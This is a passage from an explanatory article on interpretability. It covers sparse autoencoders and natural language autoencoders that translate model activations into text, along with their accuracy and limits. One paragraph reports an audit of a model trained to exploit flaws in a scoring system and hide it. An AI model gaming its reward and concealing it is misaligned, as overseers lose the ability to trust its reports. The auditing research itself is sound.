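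For nested concepts, Ayonrinde and colleagues propose sending "animal" first and "bird" only if there is an animal. They show that this always takes fewer bits than using separate latents for birds and for other animals, but the saving is negligible for rare concepts. If dogs appear in 2 per cent of inputs and half are labradors, the nested code takes 0.1614 bits per input and the separate one 0.1616. If every active latent also needs 7 bits for its value, labradors activate two latents instead of one in the nested code, which adds 0.07 bits per input, far more than the nesting saves. At a fixed dictionary size, counting bits can therefore favour absorption, just as counting active latents does.

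### Short codes that people cannot read

A zipped novel is shorter than the original and much harder to read. Similarly, the receiver in this scheme can rebuild an activation without understanding any of the latents. Specifying one latent out of 25,000 takes about 15 bits whether that latent represents tennis or a mixture of tennis, Korean text and DNA.

Ayonrinde and colleagues therefore add a second requirement, called independent additivity, that the explanation of several latents together must be the sum of their separate explanations. An SAE's decoder adds vectors, but this doesn't ensure that their meanings add too, as the earlier example of "not" and "good" shows.

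Brevity can work against readability. In *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*, Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) measured length by the number of active latents and proved that requiring purer latents can never improve the best achievable combination of length and error. In their toy model, this requirement makes length or error worse whenever the best SAE mixes concepts, because the SAE can no longer use fewer active latents by merging concepts that often occur together.

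They also used this result to check measures of readability. Among SAEs for Gemma, they looked at pairs in which one SAE had fewer active latents and less error than the other, and expected that SAE to mix concepts more. In 89 per cent of these pairs, it got the better automated explanation score. But the theorem concerns the best possible SAEs, and trained ones may fall short, so the mismatch doesn't prove that the scores are wrong.

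### Natural language autoencoders

Ordinary language is a large dictionary that people already share, and Anthropic's natural language autoencoders (NLAs) use it in place of a learned one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built each NLA from two modified copies of the model under study.

1. The verbalizer receives an activation in the place where a word's vector would normally go, and writes a description of under 500 tokens.
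2. The reconstructor reads only the description and produces a vector. It has the same layers as the original model, up to the one that produced the activation.
3. The squared distance between this vector and the original activation is the error. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning, which makes descriptions with a low error more likely.

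The verbalizer cannot read activations at first, so the researchers began by training both copies on descriptions written by Claude Opus 4.5, which read snippets of text and described what a language model might be thinking at the end of each one. After this warm start, the NLAs explained 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in activations. Joint training raised this to between 60 and 80 per cent on three Claude models.

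Low error alone doesn't require readable text. In early runs without the warm start, some descriptions became garbled while reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore also penalise the verbalizer for moving away from how it wrote after the warm start. If the reward were simply the negative squared error, the ideal verbalizer would write a text t about the activation x with probability proportional to

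q(t) × exp(−‖x − x̂(t)‖²/β).

Here q(t) is the probability that the warm-started verbalizer would write t for the same activation, x̂(t) is the reconstruction, and β is the penalty strength. This expression has the same form as the likelihood times the prior in sparse coding, but Claude's way of describing text replaces the assumption that few latents are active.

### Evidence that the descriptions are informative

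Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers. One checks whether a description reveals user traits that the conversation implies. Scores rose during training on all three models, though sometimes only slightly. On one classification test, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 per cent. The researchers note that a language model reading the original text would probably do well too, so these tests cannot show that an NLA reveals anything beyond the text.

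This was a serious problem for earlier methods of turning activations into words. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that Llama 3.1 8B answered 64 per cent of questions correctly from the text alone, the same score as the better of two methods that read its activations. When the verbalizer knew facts that the target model did not, it tended to answer from its own knowledge.

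A later test of NLAs partly answers this objection. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to judge a blogger's age, the period of a book or an essayist's native language. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions than when it read the text. The descriptions therefore contained information that Qwen had not reported, although the verbalizer's extra training may have contributed to the improvement.

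Interventions provide more direct evidence. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit in the NLA's description to a mouse. They reconstructed vectors from both versions and added the difference to the model's activation. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. In another experiment, the user asked for an odd number, but the prompt rewarded even ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model choose odd numbers more often. This is stronger evidence than the rhyme because the edited word does not appear in the answer.

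NLAs also did well in an audit of a model that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in a scoring system and hide that it was doing so. AI agents with an NLA could find the cause of this behavior without access to the training data, while SAEs did not reliably help. However, the NLA started as a copy of that model, so the verbalizer may have relied on knowledge in its own weights as well as on the activation.

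### False statements with good reconstruction

NLA descriptions often contain false statements about the text. According to *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 made correct claims about themes 64 per cent of the time, about particular people or things 28 per cent of the time, and about details 24 per cent of the time. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training, while the quality of the writing declined. They recommend reading the descriptions for themes and giving more weight to claims that recur at several tokens, because these are more often true.

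The Alignment Forum post also tests how much the warm start matters. In one experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers added a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage to the end of each of Claude's initial descriptions. Training removed it within 100 steps, because a sentence that never changes carries no information about the activation.

In another experiment, Claude wrote descriptions that were meant to be entirely false. The NLA that used these descriptions explained 68 per cent of the variance after training, compared with 70 per cent for an ordinary NLA. Only 0.7 per cent of its claims were true of the text, compared with 7.6 per cent for the ordinary one. An NLA can therefore reconstruct well even when almost all of its claims are false.

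One reason is that even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word correctly. An NLA whose initial descriptions covered only the end of the text reached 67 per cent. False claims can also carry information, because if a verbalizer always wrote "cat" for dogs and "dog" for cats, the reconstructor could learn to swap them back. The experiment used a small model and little data, and even its ordinary NLA was much less truthful than Anthropic's, so larger NLAs may behave differently.

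More training does not reliably help. Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 steps, but some later fell while reconstruction kept improving. For example, the NLA became less likely to mention a plausible method when the model solved a maths problem. Rewarding true claims made the descriptions more accurate when done during a short final phase, but made them vague when done throughout a long training run.

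### What language assumes about concepts

Language removes the need to label latents, but it favours concepts that already have words. A protein model might use a chemical property that no chemist has named, and an NLA could only describe it indirectly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also warn that a model may be unable to put some information into words, and that NLAs do not reveal the geometry of activations. For example, an NLA might describe a line of text as nearly full without showing the curve the model uses to count characters.

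Syntax is a clearer advantage of natural language, because sentences can express relations and degrees without a separate unit for every combination. A sentence can specify whether a duck is on top of a capybara or the reverse, which a list of active latents for the two animals can't. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that NLAs preserve some of this compositional structure in word-analogy tasks. Words such as "slightly" and "probably" can also express degrees, though less precisely than a latent's value.

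The limit on length works similarly to L0, but it restricts words instead of features. A common property doesn't need many words just because it is common, and one phrase can summarise several features. However, a property that hardly varies may disappear from the description, as the sentence about Carthage did.

A 500-token NLA description could take up to 7,800 bits with GPT-2's vocabulary, more than five times as many as the SAE code above. Predictable text needs fewer bits, but the main advantage of a description is that the reader already knows the language. Generating so much text for every activation also takes a lot of compute. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, so an SAE is better suited to searching large amounts of text.

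### Fluent descriptions and misleading labels

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that reconstruction tests whether a description identifies an activation, not whether the description is true. They imagine describing a state as responding to words such as "sorry" and adding that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part of this description may be enough to reconstruct the activation, so the second part could be false without making the reconstruction worse.

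SAE labels carry a similar risk, since a label can predict when a latent is active and still be wrong about what the latent does. But the SAE doesn't use the label to compute its code, so a wrong label doesn't change the latent. Researchers can test the label on thousands of inputs and correct it once. An NLA writes a new description for each activation, so checking one description gives little evidence that the next is accurate. The verbalizer can also add its own inferences, which an SAE's simple encoder has much less capacity to do.

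Anyone with the original text can check an NLA's description of it. Claims about the model's goals or beliefs are harder to check, and they matter most in a safety audit. Changing the activation can show that it affects the answer, as in the experiment with rewarded numbers. Šekrst and Geld point out that this does not show whether the activation represents a belief, an instruction or a tendency to give a certain answer. To tell these apart, researchers would need cases where each predicts a different response.
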